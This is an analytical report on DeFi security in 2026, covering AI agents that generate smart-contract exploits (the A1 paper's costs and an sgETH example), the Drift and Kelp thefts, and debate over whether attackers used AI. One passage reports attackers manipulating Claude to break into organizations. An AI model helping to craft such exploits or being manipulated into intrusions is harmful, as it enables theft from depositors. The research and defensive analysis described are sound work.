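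Large protocols were always worth some searching for flaws. With $500 million at stake, even one chance in a thousand has an expected value of $500,000, so thieves and auditors will already have made all the $20,000 searches. Any remaining flaw may need a search costing $1 million, which the expected return doesn't justify. If AI cuts that cost a hundredfold, the search costs $10,000 and becomes worthwhile. This is Guillemet's case of the system that scores 19 out of 20, and it depends on AI being able to do the deep search, not just make the shallow one cheaper. Balancer, a trading application, had a valuable flaw of this kind. In November 2025 a thief took more than $120 million from it by exploiting the direction in which it rounded numbers. The December scan did not test AI on anything that large.

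### A1's thresholds of $6,000 and $60,000

*AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation* (Gervais and Zhou, 2025), the paper on A1, gives the best-known version of this calculation with real costs. It concludes that attackers start to profit when an exploit is worth $6,000, while defenders start to profit at $60,000. It also asks whether AI agents inevitably favor attack over defense.

One test case, a token called sgETH, shows how little work a small theft can now take. The developers had left open a function that let anyone become the contract's owner. A1 first tried to give itself the right to create tokens but failed. On its second attempt, it made itself the owner and gained that right, but found no market for the tokens. On its third, it redeemed them through the protocol for 2.36 ether, worth about $3,900. That would not pay for weeks of a specialist's time, but the average cost of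 a run of A1 ranged from $0.01 to $3.59, depending on the model.

For the thresholds, Gervais and Zhou assumed that an attacker and a defender both have A1, pay $3 for each scan, and are equally likely to find a flaw first. One contract in a thousand has a flaw. If *V* is the value of the exploit, the average profit per scan is then:

- for the attacker, ½ × 0.001 × *V* − $3
- for the defender, ½ × 0.001 × 10% × *V* − $3

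The attacker breaks even when *V*, the value a thief could take, is $6,000, and the defender when it is $60,000. The "defender" is an independent researcher who reports the flaw and collects a bug bounty worth 10% of *V*, which accounts for the entire tenfold gap. If bounties paid half of *V*, the researcher would break even at $12,000. A1 is equally useful to both sides, and the asymmetry comes from the size of the bounties that protocols choose to pay.

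Higher bounties would narrow the gap, and *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (2026) suggests that they would also prevent some thefts. In its model, honest and criminal hackers race to find the same flaws, so a larger reward for severe flaws makes the honest hackers more likely to win. No protocol can sensibly pay 100%, since it would then lose as much to the researcher as to a thief. However, the calculation of the gap overstates the thief's gain, because it leaves out the cost of laundering the money and the risk of prison.

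The result also changes if the defender is the protocol's own team. A team that checks its code before launch has no rival, and it protects the contract's full value instead of earning a tenth of it. With the same $3 scan and one-in-a-thousand chance, it breaks even at $3,000, half the attacker's threshold. The headline figure, which seems to show a tenfold advantage for attackers, is therefore compatible with a twofold advantage for defenders. This assumes that the team cares about its depositors' money as much as its own, which is not always true.

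The other assumptions affect both sides equally. The $3 is slightly low for o3-pro, the strongest model tested, which averaged $3.59 per attempt. The formula also assumes that one side or the other will find every flaw, whereas o3-pro succeeded in 54% of its runs. Correcting these assumptions raises both thresholds but leaves the ratio between them at ten to one. The assumed frequency of flaws looks reasonable, since the December scan found two in 2,849 contracts, or about one in 1,400, but the thresholds depend heavily on it. If only one contract in 100,000 has a flaw, the attacker needs $600,000 and the researcher $6 million.

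Competition can also make small thefts unprofitable. The December scan's profit of $218 assumed that nobody else was trying to exploit the same two flaws. With one equally fast rival, the scan would have collected half the money on average, for a net loss of about $1,600, and both flaws attracted rivals. As more people run cheap scans, the smallest flaws may become unprofitable for everyone.

### How much protection obscurity gave

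Cryptographers have distrusted the argument's premise since at least 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs advised that a military cipher should remain safe even if the enemy captures the system. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (Park and Park, 2026) supports that view with a mathematical model in which hackers choose between an open system that costs nothing to examine and a closed one that costs something. Thieves generally expect to gain more from a flaw than honest researchers do, so they are more willing to pay that cost. The closed system attracts fewer hackers, but a larger share of them are thieves, and a thief is more likely to find the flaw first.

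If this applies to DeFi, hard-to-read code was never as safe as it looked, because it discouraged the people who would have reported its flaws. Some of them might return if AI makes the code easier to read. But the theorem assumes so many hackers that someone almost always examines each system. With five expected, the chance that nobody looks is below 0.7%. For a forgotten contract that attracts an average of 0.1 hackers, the same formula puts it at about 90%. The theorem describes large, widely studied protocols well, but it doesn't rule out that neglect protected small ones, where the argument that AI removes the protection of complexity is strongest.

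Attackers can overlook a flaw even when it is worth a fair amount. One of the two flaws found in the December scan would have yielded nearly $19,000 in June, when the token's trading pools were at their largest, and about $2,500 in October. The June figure is three times A1's threshold for attackers, yet the flaw was still there in October.

*Insecurity Through Obscurity* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) examined contracts whose owners had kept the source code private, partly to deter attacks. It found 1,046 vulnerable trading bots without using AI. A determined attacker could therefore find flaws in hidden code before language models were good at it, and AI mainly increases the number of people who can.

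### First reports of attacks on old contracts

If the cost argument is right, thieves will turn first to old, neglected and unpublished code. Such code often has simple flaws, few honest researchers are looking at it, and a human attacker would have needed too long to work through it. Reports of attacks on old code began before the April thefts. In December 2025, thieves hacked contracts belonging to Ribbon Finance, Rari Capital and Yearn, all prominent in the DeFi boom of 2020 to 2022. Protos' *Legacy DeFi platforms lose $27M as hacking spree continues into 2026* (2026) mentioned speculation that hackers were using AI to search forgotten code.

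In January a thief took about $26 million from the crypto project Truebit by exploiting a flaw in a contract from 2021. The contract calculated the price of its tokens from the size of the order. When the number in that calculation grew too large, it returned to zero, so an enormous order cost almost nothing. The thief bought tokens this way and sold them back to the project's pool at the normal price. A second attacker soon took just under $300,000 worth of tokens. The crypto news site DL News found no public record of an outside audit. The security researcher Weilin Li said attacks on older protocols were a growing trend.

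The security firm Halborn noted in its account of the theft that Truebit's source code was private. Another firm, Cantina, suggested that leaving code unpublished might once have slowed attackers enough to help, but that AI had changed the economics. Cantina also pointed out that Truebit could have upgraded its contracts at any time in those five years.

Truebit's contract was old, neglected and unpublished, as the argument predicts, but it was also large, which the argument doesn't explain. By the arithmetic above, even a 1% chance of finding a $26 million flaw would have justified spending $260,000 on a search, so the contract was worth a specialist's time long before AI. Perhaps capable attackers didn't know the contract was there, or assumed someone else had already checked it. AI may help thieves as much by checking everything, including contracts people overlooked, as by making each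 check cheaper.

By late March, specialists were describing broader activity. In DL News' *Crypto hackers armed with AI stand to make millions of dollars*, Gabi Urrutia of Halborn said AI had made it cheaper and faster to search old contracts, and that it could do more damage even without new types of flaw. The site reported that hackers were now searching even where they stood to gain only a few hundred dollars. Stephen Ajayi of the security firm Hacken had seen attackers try the same exploit on many contracts at once and probe thousands of contracts within minutes.

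Ajayi's observations are good evidence of automation but weak evidence of AI, because an ordinary script can send the same attack to thousands of contracts. He called the patterns "consistent with AI-driven automation", and his observations support little more than that. Urrutia and Ajayi both work for firms that sell protection against these attacks. The evidence for the run of thefts from old contracts doesn't rely on their statements, but several hacks over two months could also be the work of a few thieves interested in old code.

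### Whether defenders can run the same search

Developers can buy the same search at the same price, and they can run it before launch, when there is no money to steal and a mistake is easy to correct. They often have time afterwards as well. When Gervais and Zhou traced past thefts, half of the flaws they could date had been on the blockchain for more than 24 days before anyone used them. They estimated that o3-pro had a 46.5% chance of producing a working exploit before the thief if it started immediately, and 21% if it started a week late. (Their abstract gives a much steeper fall, from 86–89% to 6–21%, but the first range measures only whether the models are fast enough, while the second also takes account of how often they succeed.)

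AI also makes other parts of a defender's job easier, including understanding the code, proving that a flaw is real and drafting a fix. Guillemet accepted this but denied that it would restore the old balance between attackers and defenders. A defender has to find every flaw because a thief needs only one, so a tool that finds most flaws helps the thief more. Chaliasos reported that his firm's AI tools had found real vulnerabilities in several cryptographic libraries but had missed others that the firm discovered later.

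*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) concludes that an attacker should stop searching for flaws once the defender's rate of discovering them, multiplied by the rate of repairing them, reaches a threshold. The threshold rises with the value of the target and the attacker's productivity, and falls as attacks get more expensive. If AI makes both sides a hundred times more productive at searching, the threshold and the defender's discovery rate both rise a hundredfold, so neither side gains an advantage. If only the attacker uses AI, the defender falls far behind. If the defender can't repair flaws, the product is zero, and no amount of searching will deter the attacker.

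DeFi teams often deploy contracts that nobody can change. Even when a repair is possible, AI models may not manage it, especially in difficult cases. In the June benchmark by Huang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 produced a working patch for 22.6% of the easy cases and 11.1% of the hard ones, while the leading models' exploitation scores stayed above 25% on the hard cases. If a flawed contract can't be changed, the main remedy is to get the money out, but a public warning to depositors also alerts thieves.

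Old contracts often have nobody to do even that. The team behind the December scan could not reach either developer, even though those contracts were recent. Almost any project can afford a $3 scan, so these contracts need someone who still feels responsible for them, not a cheaper search.

Developers of new protocols can protect them more reliably by writing less code. Complexity gave developers more chances to make mistakes, but it also made contracts hard to read, which offset some of the harm. Once AI makes contracts easy to read, complexity offers little protection, and a simpler contract has fewer flaws to find.

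### Stolen keys and deceived employees

The Drift and Kelp thefts brought the cost argument to a wide audience, but it doesn't explain either of them. Neither required searching for an obscure error in a contract, and A1 excludes attacks that depend on private keys or administrators' permissions. The argument fits April's many small exploits better.

State-backed groups may also have had the least to gain from cheaper searches. Carlini and colleagues left them out of their cost model because they already had all the resources they needed, and the models of May 2025 were unlikely to help them much. The same paper suggests how AI could make deception more common. Tailoring an attack to one victim takes so much human effort that criminals have rarely done it unless the victim was very valuable. The impostors who targeted Drift spent six months winning the trust of its contributors. If AI can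 do part of that work, smaller companies become worth targeting this way too, and simpler contracts will not protect them.

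## 15 May 2026: Bloomberg's report, the evidence of AI use and the question of preparedness

Some investigators believed that AI had helped the Drift and Kelp thieves in ways other than finding code flaws. Bloomberg reported this view on 15 May, in the article that the Miami Herald also carried. Its main source was TRM Labs, which traces stolen crypto. Nick Carlsen, a former FBI analyst who investigates North Korean crypto crime at TRM, said "I highly suspect that North Koreans used AI to engineer both" hacks, because "this is all stuff North Korea never used to do".

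Nicholas Smart, chief intelligence officer at Crystal Intelligence, another firm that investigates crypto theft, said there was now "no room for error in security". Bloomberg reported no evidence that the thieves had access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic declined to tell Bloomberg whether it had repeated the December smart-contract test with that model, but published the results a week later.

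TRM Labs was more cautious in its own publication, *North Korea Stole 76% of All Crypto Hack Value in 2026* (2026), writing only that its analysts "have begun to speculate" about the use of AI in reconnaissance (studying a target) and social engineering (deceiving its staff). Bloomberg attributed to the firm the larger claim that the hackers appeared to have used AI to select targets and design exploits. Carlsen may have known more than TRM had published, or he may have been giving a personal opinion. Bloomberg's article cites no file, log or message showing that AI was used in either theft.

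### The signs investigators relied on

More than half a dozen cybersecurity researchers told Bloomberg that detecting AI use is not an exact science. They infer it from an attack's sophistication, its methods and how hard the target seems to have been to find. They also pointed to how quickly criminals now design exploits, and treated the abrupt rise in thefts as a clear indicator in itself. The reasoning is that a theft looks too clever, well aimed or fast for the suspects to have managed without help, and AI is the help that recently became available. This is a sensible way to form a suspicion, but each sign is evidence of AI only if it would be hard to explain without AI, and most have other explanations.

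Carlsen's case for AI use rests mainly on how sophisticated the thefts were, and parts of both were new. TRM Labs thinks the months of face-to-face meetings with Drift's contributors may be unprecedented in North Korea's crypto thefts. Bloomberg also described borrowing against stolen rsETH on Aave as a new way to launder money. But AI could have helped least with the meetings, which suggest a patient team with money to travel.

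Most of the other methods had precedents. In February 2025, North Korean hackers took $1.46 billion from the exchange Bybit, the largest crypto theft on record. They compromised Safe{Wallet}, the outside software that Bybit's staff used to approve transfers. Mandiant and CrowdStrike believe, with medium confidence, that the same group robbed Kelp. In both cases, the hackers broke into a supplier and fed false information to whoever had to approve the transaction. The independent researchers whom LayerZero cites found the Kelp theft consistent with the group's earlier operations, which is nearly the opposite of what Carlsen said.

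The Drift thieves also used familiar tricks. The *DPRK Crypto Threats Report* lists fake investors, fraudulent job interviews and malicious code repositories as North Korea's usual ways into a company, and concludes that over nearly a decade its hackers have targeted people far more than code. The use of fake collateral resembles a publicly reported 2022 attack on Mango Markets, another Solana exchange, in which a trader pushed up the price of a thinly traded token and borrowed against it.

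The Kelp thieves also left part of the money on Arbitrum, where the Security Council could seize it. TRM calls this decision almost inexplicable, and any competent adviser, human or AI, would have warned them against it.

Bloomberg's article omits one argument for AI use that these objections do not answer. TRM attributes the two thefts to separate North Korean groups. If both groups became more ambitious in the same month, a common cause is more likely than a coincidence, and that cause could be a new tool. But there are only two cases, and both groups work for the same government, so the common cause could instead be money, staff or experience shared between them.

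### Choice of target, speed and the record number of exploits

Kelp's weakness was not hard to find, because anyone can read an application's verifier settings on the blockchain. The Defiant's *Dune Analytics Reveals 47% of LayerZero OApps Use Minimal DVN Security* reports that 47% of a sample of 2,665 contracts relied on a single verifier, which is about 1,250 applications. Once the thieves were inside LayerZero's systems, they needed an application that trusted only LayerZero's verifier and held a lot of money, and they could have found one by sorting a list. Loke, in *47% of LayerZero OApps Could be the Next Kelp DAO*, estimated that more than $4.5 billion was still exposed through the same setting after the theft.

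LayerZero says it had advised Kelp against using a single verifier. A LayerZero spokesperson also confirmed to CryptoNewz (2026) that, as a researcher named Sujith had said, the company's bug bounty did not cover single-verifier setups. The company's reason was that anyone could otherwise deploy an application, make themselves its only verifier and claim a reward. That is fair, but it meant that a researcher who spotted Kelp's setup could not expect a reward from LayerZero for reporting it.

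The order of events makes it less plausible that AI selected Drift as a target. The fake trading firm approached Drift's contributors in the autumn of 2025. Drift did not remove the timelock from its Security Council until 27 March 2026, five days before the theft, so the thieves could not have chosen it for that weakness. They presumably chose it because it was large, and then waited for an opening.

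Speed is poor evidence of AI use in both cases. Drift's thieves emptied the exchange within minutes, but an ordinary script can do that. Neither group of attackers rushed its preparations. Drift's thieves began theirs on the blockchain on 11 March, when they withdrew 10 ether from Tornado Cash. At LayerZero, the intruders explored the company's systems from 30 March to 16 April and altered the servers only in the last two days.

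The record number of exploits in April is better evidence of AI use, but by thieves other than North Korea's best teams. By TRM's count, the Drift and Kelp hacks made up 3% of the year's incidents up to the end of April and 76% of the money stolen. TRM also found that North Korea's best teams were attacking no more often than before, so the record came from other thieves, who mostly took small amounts. This is the pattern to expect if AI makes searching for vulnerabilities cheaper.

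The jump could have other causes. A growing number of contracts gives thieves more to attack, but that number doesn't double in a month. Copycats are a more plausible cause, since a few people repeatedly reusing published exploits could produce a sudden increase. One month's count isn't enough to distinguish them from a large number of newcomers using AI.

### What direct evidence would look like

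In other cases, investigators have had more evidence than the style of an attack. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that attackers had manipulated Claude to try to break into about 30 organizations, and had succeeded in a few. The company could tell because the attackers were using its own model. Help Net Security's *With AI's help, North Korean hackers stumbled into a near-undetectable attack* describes a North Korean group that the security firm Expel calls HexagonalRodent. Expel had data from the group's operations showing that the hackers used ChatGPT and Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI.

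The evidence that Kimsuky, another North Korean group, uses AI is weaker. According to The Block's *North Korea's Kimsuky integrates AI into cyberattacks targeting crypto and finance* (2026), the South Korean security firm Genians found phishing documents about digital assets and investment strategies. The documents' natural language, consistent formatting and design looked typical of AI-generated content. This is again an inference from appearance, although AI's style is easier to recognize in a document than in a hack.

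Neither group is known to have taken part in the Drift or Kelp thefts. But if some North Korean hackers routinely use chatbots, it would be surprising if the country's best teams had never asked one for help with an email or a piece of code. Carlsen is probably right that AI was involved somewhere. However, there is little evidence that AI let the thieves do something they could not have done without it, which is the claim that matters for DeFi's defenders.

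LayerZero's forensic report, published three days after Bloomberg's article, describes two hidden remote-access programs on the developer's computer and code that falsified the servers' replies, fragments of which Mandiant recovered from crash files. The report does not mention AI, but this counts only slightly against Carlsen, because the thieves would have used any AI model on their own computers, and the recovered code doesn't show whether a person or a model wrote it. Mandiant also never found the component that decided which replies to falsify.

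Other skeptics made the same point about proof. Meir Dolev of the security firm Cyvers saw only limited public forensic evidence of AI use. Cointelegraph, a crypto news site, found that no April attack had been conclusively tied to a flaw discovered by AI. Both statements are accurate, but they would probably be true whether or not the thieves had used AI. The Drift and Kelp thefts also could not have met Cointelegraph's test, since neither used a code flaw. Even Brave New Coin's *After Kelp, DeFi Faces an AI Problem* (2026), which warns about AI, treated Kelp as a configuration error and AI as a tool that the next class of attackers would have.

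### TrueNorth's scan of Kelp

Two days after the Kelp theft, a story spread that an AI tool had flagged the risk beforehand. BroadChain's *Open-Source AI Tool Warned of $292 Million Kelp DAO Vulnerability* (2026) summarizes the developer's account that TrueNorth's open-source audit tool examined Kelp on 6 April, twelve days before the theft, and flagged its bridge settings as opaque and a possible single point of failure. The tool also flagged a resemblance to the earlier thefts from the Ronin and Harmony bridges. BroadChain's *Open Source AI Tool Warned of Kelp DAO's $292 Million Vulnerability* (2026), published the same evening, adds that the risk extended across 16 blockchains.

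This was a good question, and auditors of Kelp's contracts had no reason to raise it. But the tool reported only that it could not tell how many verifiers Kelp relied on, and did not discover that there was just one. It gave Kelp 72 points out of 100, or medium risk, and did not rate the bridge as high-risk. The tool's developer later admitted that the score was too lenient. The scan is also not evidence of the thieves' methods, since they had deceived LayerZero's developer a month before it.

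The tool is a set of written instructions for an AI agent, plus a few scripts. Li published a revised version in *DeFi Security Audit* after the theft. A protocol starts with 100 points and loses some for each warning sign. The new version deducts 15 points if a protocol uses one bridge provider on five or more blockchains, a rule marked "Kelp lesson". It deducts another 8 if at least three lending protocols accept the bridged token as collateral without rate limits, which cap how much value can move in a given time. If both rules applied to Kelp and its score was otherwise unchanged, it would fall from 72 to 49, only one point inside the high-risk band even though the revision was made with hindsight.

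Li's revised tool also includes a script that checks LayerZero verifier settings, so the answer to April's open question was available to anyone who looked in the right place, including Kelp's depositors. It is harder to know how much attention the original warning deserved, because nearly half of LayerZero's applications used the same setup. A tool like this would have flagged hundreds of bridges that were not robbed, and the developers of those bridges had no reason to publicize the result.

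### DeFi compared with banks

If a patient team could rob Drift and Kelp with or without AI, the sector had a problem that better code would not fix. The Bloomberg article in the Miami Herald compared DeFi with banks, mostly unfavorably. Supervisors routinely test large banks' cyber defenses, whereas oversight of DeFi is fragmented. The Turkish crypto site COINTURK noted in *Kelp DAO saldırısı sonrası Aave'de 6 milyar dolarlık çıkış* that no law required even the largest protocols to undergo continuous audits or live simulated attacks.

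Simulated attacks would have been the more useful of the two. A tester who offered a LayerZero engineer an infected repository, or sent Drift's signers a disguised transaction, would have tested the weaknesses the thieves used. The nonprofit Security Alliance concluded from the Kelp theft that attackers had moved beyond smart contracts and that a code audit was no longer enough. It also warned about safeguards that only look independent, such as a wallet that needs three of five signatures when four of the signers use the same custodian.

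Banks can also stop a suspicious transfer. In 2016, North Korean hackers ordered transfers of almost $1 billion from the account of Bangladesh's central bank, but other banks blocked most of the payments and the hackers got about $81 million. In DeFi, the power to block a transfer depends on where the money is. Arbitrum's council froze what the Kelp thieves had left there, but the thieves used THORChain, a service for swapping assets between blockchains, to turn about $175 million of ether into bitcoin. THORChain's developers and validators say they cannot reject transactions, though TRM Labs doubts that this has always been true.

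Bloomberg reported only that security budgets vary widely between projects. LayerZero's experience suggests that money helps less than one might hope. The company already required multi-factor login and ran threat-detection software on its developers' computers, but the software missed the malware and the intruders used stolen login sessions. In May, large banks had the advantage of access to Mythos Preview for testing their own systems, which money alone could not buy.

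DeFi differs most from banking in who bears the losses. Bank depositors usually have deposit insurance, and a central bank can lend to a sound bank during a run. COINTURK put DeFi's entire on-chain insurance market at a few hundred million dollars, less than 1% of the roughly $100 billion in deposits. A single theft the size of Kelp's could use up much of that insurance. Aave's depositors depended instead on a rescue that its founder and allies had to negotiate during the run. Khaleej Times' *DeFi losses top $742m as Kelp exploit reignites risk and regulation debate* (2026) quotes Sergej Kunz, co-founder of the trading service 1inch, as saying that protocols which accepted rsETH without enough scrutiny had left users "taking on risks that they never understood".

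Monet Supply, head of risk at the lending protocol Spark, called the episode a stress test and said that protocols with cautious collateral rules and deposit limits had coped better. He has a point, since protocols were not all equally affected, but this episode, unlike a bank supervisor's stress test, put depositors' money at risk.

### Wall Street and regulators

Investment banks were already worried about preparedness before Bloomberg's May article. On 21 April Andrew Moss, who covers digital assets at Jefferies, warned that the Kelp theft could slow Wall Street's adoption of blockchain technology. According to Bloomberg Law's *Wall Street's Crypto Ambitions Dealt a Setback by Latest Hack* (2026), his reason was that banks, asset managers and payments companies had spent the past year building products on systems similar to the ones the hackers attacked. Many of these products involve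 tokenization, which means issuing conventional assets such as shares or funds as tokens on a blockchain. ForkLog reported that the market for such tokens had grown by about 400% since 2025, to more than $30 billion.

Moss expected a temporary slowdown while companies reassessed the risks, and he thought the damage was unlikely to reach traditional markets. JPMorgan analysts were more pessimistic about DeFi itself, arguing, according to Crypto Valley Journal, that frequent security incidents kept institutions away and that total value locked (TVL) had hardly grown when measured in ether instead of dollars. If so, the sector's apparent recovery owed more to rising token prices than to new deposits. The Defiant's *Kelp Hack Exposed the DeFi Scaffolding* cites their estimate that about $20 billion of TVL disappeared within days of the theft.

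Standard Chartered disagreed. Its head of digital assets research, Geoffrey Kendrick, published a note on 29 April titled "DeFi - Bent, not broken". He kept the bank's forecast of a $2 trillion market for tokenized assets, as CMC Crypto News' *Standard Chartered Holds $2T RWA Outlook After $292M DeFi Hack* reported. The two sides disagree less than it seems. Tokenization could grow quickly while DeFi stagnates, because institutions can issue tokenized funds without putting money into a lending pool.

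Regulators moved more slowly than the analysts. Khaleej Times expected the losses to bring closer scrutiny in the United Arab Emirates, where Dubai wants to attract crypto companies, but it quoted only people from the industry. COINTURK reported that regulators, notably in the European Union, were working on transparency and disclosure rules. Such rules could do some good, since Kelp's depositors would have benefited from a plain statement that the bridge relied on a single verifier, whose failure could cause a total loss there. A rule that only required more audits of contract code would not have addressed either of the April thefts.

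### Carlsen's proposal to hack the thieves

Carlsen told Bloomberg that efforts to keep out North Korean hackers armed with AI would ultimately fail. "You don't win this kind of campaign playing defense," he said. He said the thieves "need to be hacked", and wanted the victims' side to take back the stolen crypto using the thieves' own methods.

There is a reasonable case for this. North Korea has stolen more than $6 billion in crypto since 2017 by TRM Labs' count, and its hackers have little reason to fear arrest at home. TRM expected Drift's thieves to take months or years to cash out, which would leave plenty of time to look for the keys. The FBI did something similar in 2021, when it obtained the key to a wallet holding part of the ransom paid by Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, and seized the bitcoin under a warrant.

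A private company has no such warrant. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to break into someone else's computer, and it exempts law enforcement and intelligence agencies but not victims of theft. A 2017 bill, the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, would have let victims hack back, but it did not pass.

Hitting the right target is also difficult. When TRM published its findings, it had not determined which North Korean group robbed Drift. It reported that Chinese intermediaries, not the North Koreans, were handling almost all the laundering of the money stolen from Kelp. Someone trying to recover that money would therefore be breaking into computers in China, and might take other people's funds along with it.

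The seizure on Arbitrum is the closest anyone came to Carlsen's idea that spring, although the council did not have to break into anyone's computer. But a raid that recovers only part of the money may make the rest impossible to recover. Galaxy, a crypto investment firm, observed that the thief's wallet began sending its remaining funds to new addresses immediately after the seizure. TRM believes the freeze alerted the hackers and prompted them to rush the funds through THORChain.

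The two April thefts are also weak evidence that defense is hopeless, because both victims lacked cheap safeguards. Carlsen may be right that a determined state will eventually get past stronger defenses too, but these thefts did not test that.

Victims who can afford lawyers can go to court instead. In November the exchange Binance obtained a $6.5 billion worldwide freezing order from Abu Dhabi's courts after a hack on 29 October, according to DL News' *Binance obtains $6.5 billion freezing order for stolen crypto*. Such an order can bind exchanges and other companies under a court's jurisdiction, but it cannot move coins out of a wallet without the key.

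## Late May 2026: the claim that all of DeFi is unsafe, and the replies

Manuel Aráoz wrote on X on 26 May that he now considered all of DeFi unsafe and had been privately telling friends and family to close every position. That included positions in three protocols that people in the sector regard as low-risk: Aave; Compound, an older lender; and MakerDAO, which issues a dollar-linked token against collateral.

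The Block's *OpenZeppelin founder says he now considers 'all of DeFi' unsafe* (2026) gives Aráoz's two reasons. Coding agents were "superhuman at finding vulnerabilities", and defenders had to fix every bug while attackers needed just one. Guillemet of Ledger had made the second point two months earlier without telling anyone to withdraw funds. Aráoz drew a stronger reaction because he co-founded OpenZeppelin, the audit firm whose library of ready-made contracts much of DeFi uses.

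"Superhuman" went a little beyond the published evidence. Four days before the post, Anthropic had reported that Claude Mythos Preview exploited all 12 of its recent test cases, but few people had access to that model. In the published tests of public models, the best agents found fewer than half of the flaws that human auditors had reported. But the agents were much faster and cheaper than people, which may matter more than thoroughness to a thief with thousands of contracts to check.

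### Aráoz and OpenZeppelin

Some outlets misstated Aráoz's job. PYMNTS's *Security Chief Warns of AI’s Outsized Threat to DeFi* called him OpenZeppelin's chief executive, and BeInCrypto's *Blockchain Security Expert Warns All DeFi Unsafe as AI Agents Outpace Auditors* (2026) called him an OpenZeppelin executive. OpenZeppelin says its chief executive is Demian Brener. In a statement on 27 May, which appears in EtherWorld's *OpenZeppelin Clarifies AI & DeFi Security Position* (2026), the company said that Aráoz was its chief technology officer until he left in 2019 and that his posts do not reflect its position.

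The mistake made the warning seem weightier than it was. Coming from the head of a leading audit firm, the post would have meant that people who check DeFi code every day had given up on it. The mistake also helped his critics, some of whom dismissed the post as fear marketing for OpenZeppelin. He was unlikely to be promoting the company, since he had left it seven years earlier and its own marketing ran counter to his warning. In May, OpenZeppelin began selling a subscription for continuous security reviews. The announcement, *Introducing Continuous Security Program*, attributes most of the largest recent hacks to off-chain attacks rather than bugs that auditors missed. That explanation suits an audit firm, but the Drift and Kelp hacks both fit it.

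### Replies from the industry

OpenZeppelin replied to Aráoz that AI risk called for better security, not "retreat from DeFi". The company accepted that AI was a real threat but said its researchers also used AI every day to catch more flaws. Hayden Adams, founder of the trading protocol Uniswap, and Stani Kulechov, founder of Aave, made the same point in Gizmodo's *Crypto Security Pioneer*. According to CryptoSlate's *Have AI agents made the entire $148 billion DeFi sector unsafe?*, Adams also argued that AI would mostly expose weak code and rushed launches, while well-built contracts could remain very secure.

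Kulechov added that DeFi had matured, with better oracles, limits on how much of each asset a lender accepts, and automated monitoring. The record up to the end of 2025 supports him. *The Ecosystem Vulnerability Scoreboard*, by the bug bounty company Immunefi, found that thefts from DeFi protocols fell from $2.62 billion in 2022 to $680 million in 2025, and the median theft from $6 million to $1.5 million. But losses in April 2026 alone were almost as large as in all of 2025, and much of the damage was at Kulechov's own protocol.

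Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, had also taken an optimistic view in a post on 18 May, eight days before Aráoz's claim, quoted in EtherWorld's *Vitalik Buterin Predicts AI-Secured Blockchain Future* (2026). He was answering a general claim that AI bug-finding would make secure code impossible. A major reason for his optimism was AI-assisted formal verification, in which developers use AI to help produce a mathematical proof that code satisfies a written specification.

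Jacob Franek, an investor at the crypto accelerator Alliance, applied that idea to Aráoz's warning. He called the danger temporary, because Mythos or its successor would probably be about as good as AI gets at finding exploits, and developers would soon use the same models to verify new contracts before launch. The first prediction was poor, since models have kept improving at hacking, but his argument doesn't depend on it, because a correct proof holds however capable the attacker is. He acknowledged a bigger gap, which is that verification would not cover failures outside the application, such as a collapse in the value of collateral. That is how the Kelp theft reached Aave. Verification also does little for the billions of dollars already in older contracts.

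Franek also made a better argument. If Aráoz were right, he said, thieves would already have emptied every major protocol, especially those holding the most money. Anyone can attack Aave at any time, and the reward would be enormous, so each month without a successful attack on its code is some evidence that the code is sound. But this evidence is weaker than it looks. Balancer's contracts had passed several audits and run for years before a thief found the rounding flaw in them. Access to the strongest model was also still restricted in May, so the large protocols had survived only attacks made with the tools attackers could get.

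Others agreed that there was a problem but rejected the advice. Banteg, a pseudonymous developer at Yearn Finance, agreed that attackers had an advantage and told depositors to avoid new and exotic protocols and stay with older, tested ones. That is sensible if "tested" means that many capable people have examined the code and a lot of money depends on it. The thefts from Truebit and other old contracts had shown that age alone is a bad guide to safety.

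Richard Liu, co-founder of Huma Finance, compared DeFi with the early days of online shopping. Card networks grew despite fraud because they limited transactions, watched for suspicious ones and had rules on who bore the loss. He wanted DeFi protocols that a single stolen key or coding error could not empty. The comparison leaves out the bank's ability to reverse a payment, which is probably the feature cardholders value most.

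Christopher, writing for the crypto newsletter Bankless, called Aráoz's diagnosis right "though a little trite" and his advice alarmist. Christopher thought DeFi needed defensive AI agents and better insurance, and cited Zyfai, a company whose agents move customers' deposits between protocols. Zyfai said its agents noticed the trouble at Aave and Kelp early and moved money to safer pools. That helps Zyfai's customers, but a pool that has lent out its money can't repay everyone at once, so when agents withdraw first, slower depositors are left with the losses. Christopher was also personally staying out of DeFi and expected to do so "for some time", which is close to what Aráoz had told his friends to do.

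### The causes of April's losses

The most common objection was that Aráoz had blamed the wrong thing. Marc Zeller, founder of the Aave Chan Initiative, a group long active in Aave's governance, called the post "a moronic thing to say". He said less than 10% of DeFi's problems in the past year had come from the code, and blamed poor risk settings, badly managed collateral and weak operational security. MEXC's *AI Coding Agents Have Made All DeFi Unsafe, Security Expert Says* (2026) quotes Sam McPherson, co-founder of the development company Phoenix Labs, calling the leading protocols' contracts "quite safe these days". Another developer said real contract exploits hardly happened any more.

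April's figures seem to prove them right. CryptoPotato gives CertiK's breakdown of the month's $650 million by cause:

- wallet compromise, $611 million
- price manipulation, $18.8 million
- code vulnerabilities, $16.9 million
- phishing, $3.5 million
- attacks on websites and apps, $0.5 million

Code flaws account for 2.6% of the money lost in April. The losses were overwhelmingly operational because of two thefts, Drift and Kelp, which made up $577 million. Code flaws caused 23% of the remaining losses of roughly $73 million, and code flaws and price manipulation together caused almost half. Among the other thefts, Halborn's *Month in Review* (2026) describes a stolen administrator's key that cost Wasabi Protocol about $5 million and a flaw at Aftermath Finance that let a thief set a negative fee and collect $1.14 million.

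Zeller's 10% is hard to reconcile with the wider record. Balancer alone lost $128 million by Immunefi's figure, nearly 12% of the roughly $1.1 billion that DeFi lost in the twelve months before Aráoz's post. The claim looks worse when measured by incidents instead of dollars. In CertiK's *Hack3D* (2026), which covers the first half of the year, code flaws caused 204 of 344 incidents, though only about 12% of the losses. That is more than one incident a day, which contradicts the claim that contract exploits hardly happen. Zeller may have arrived at 10% by counting bad debts and other mishaps as well as thefts.

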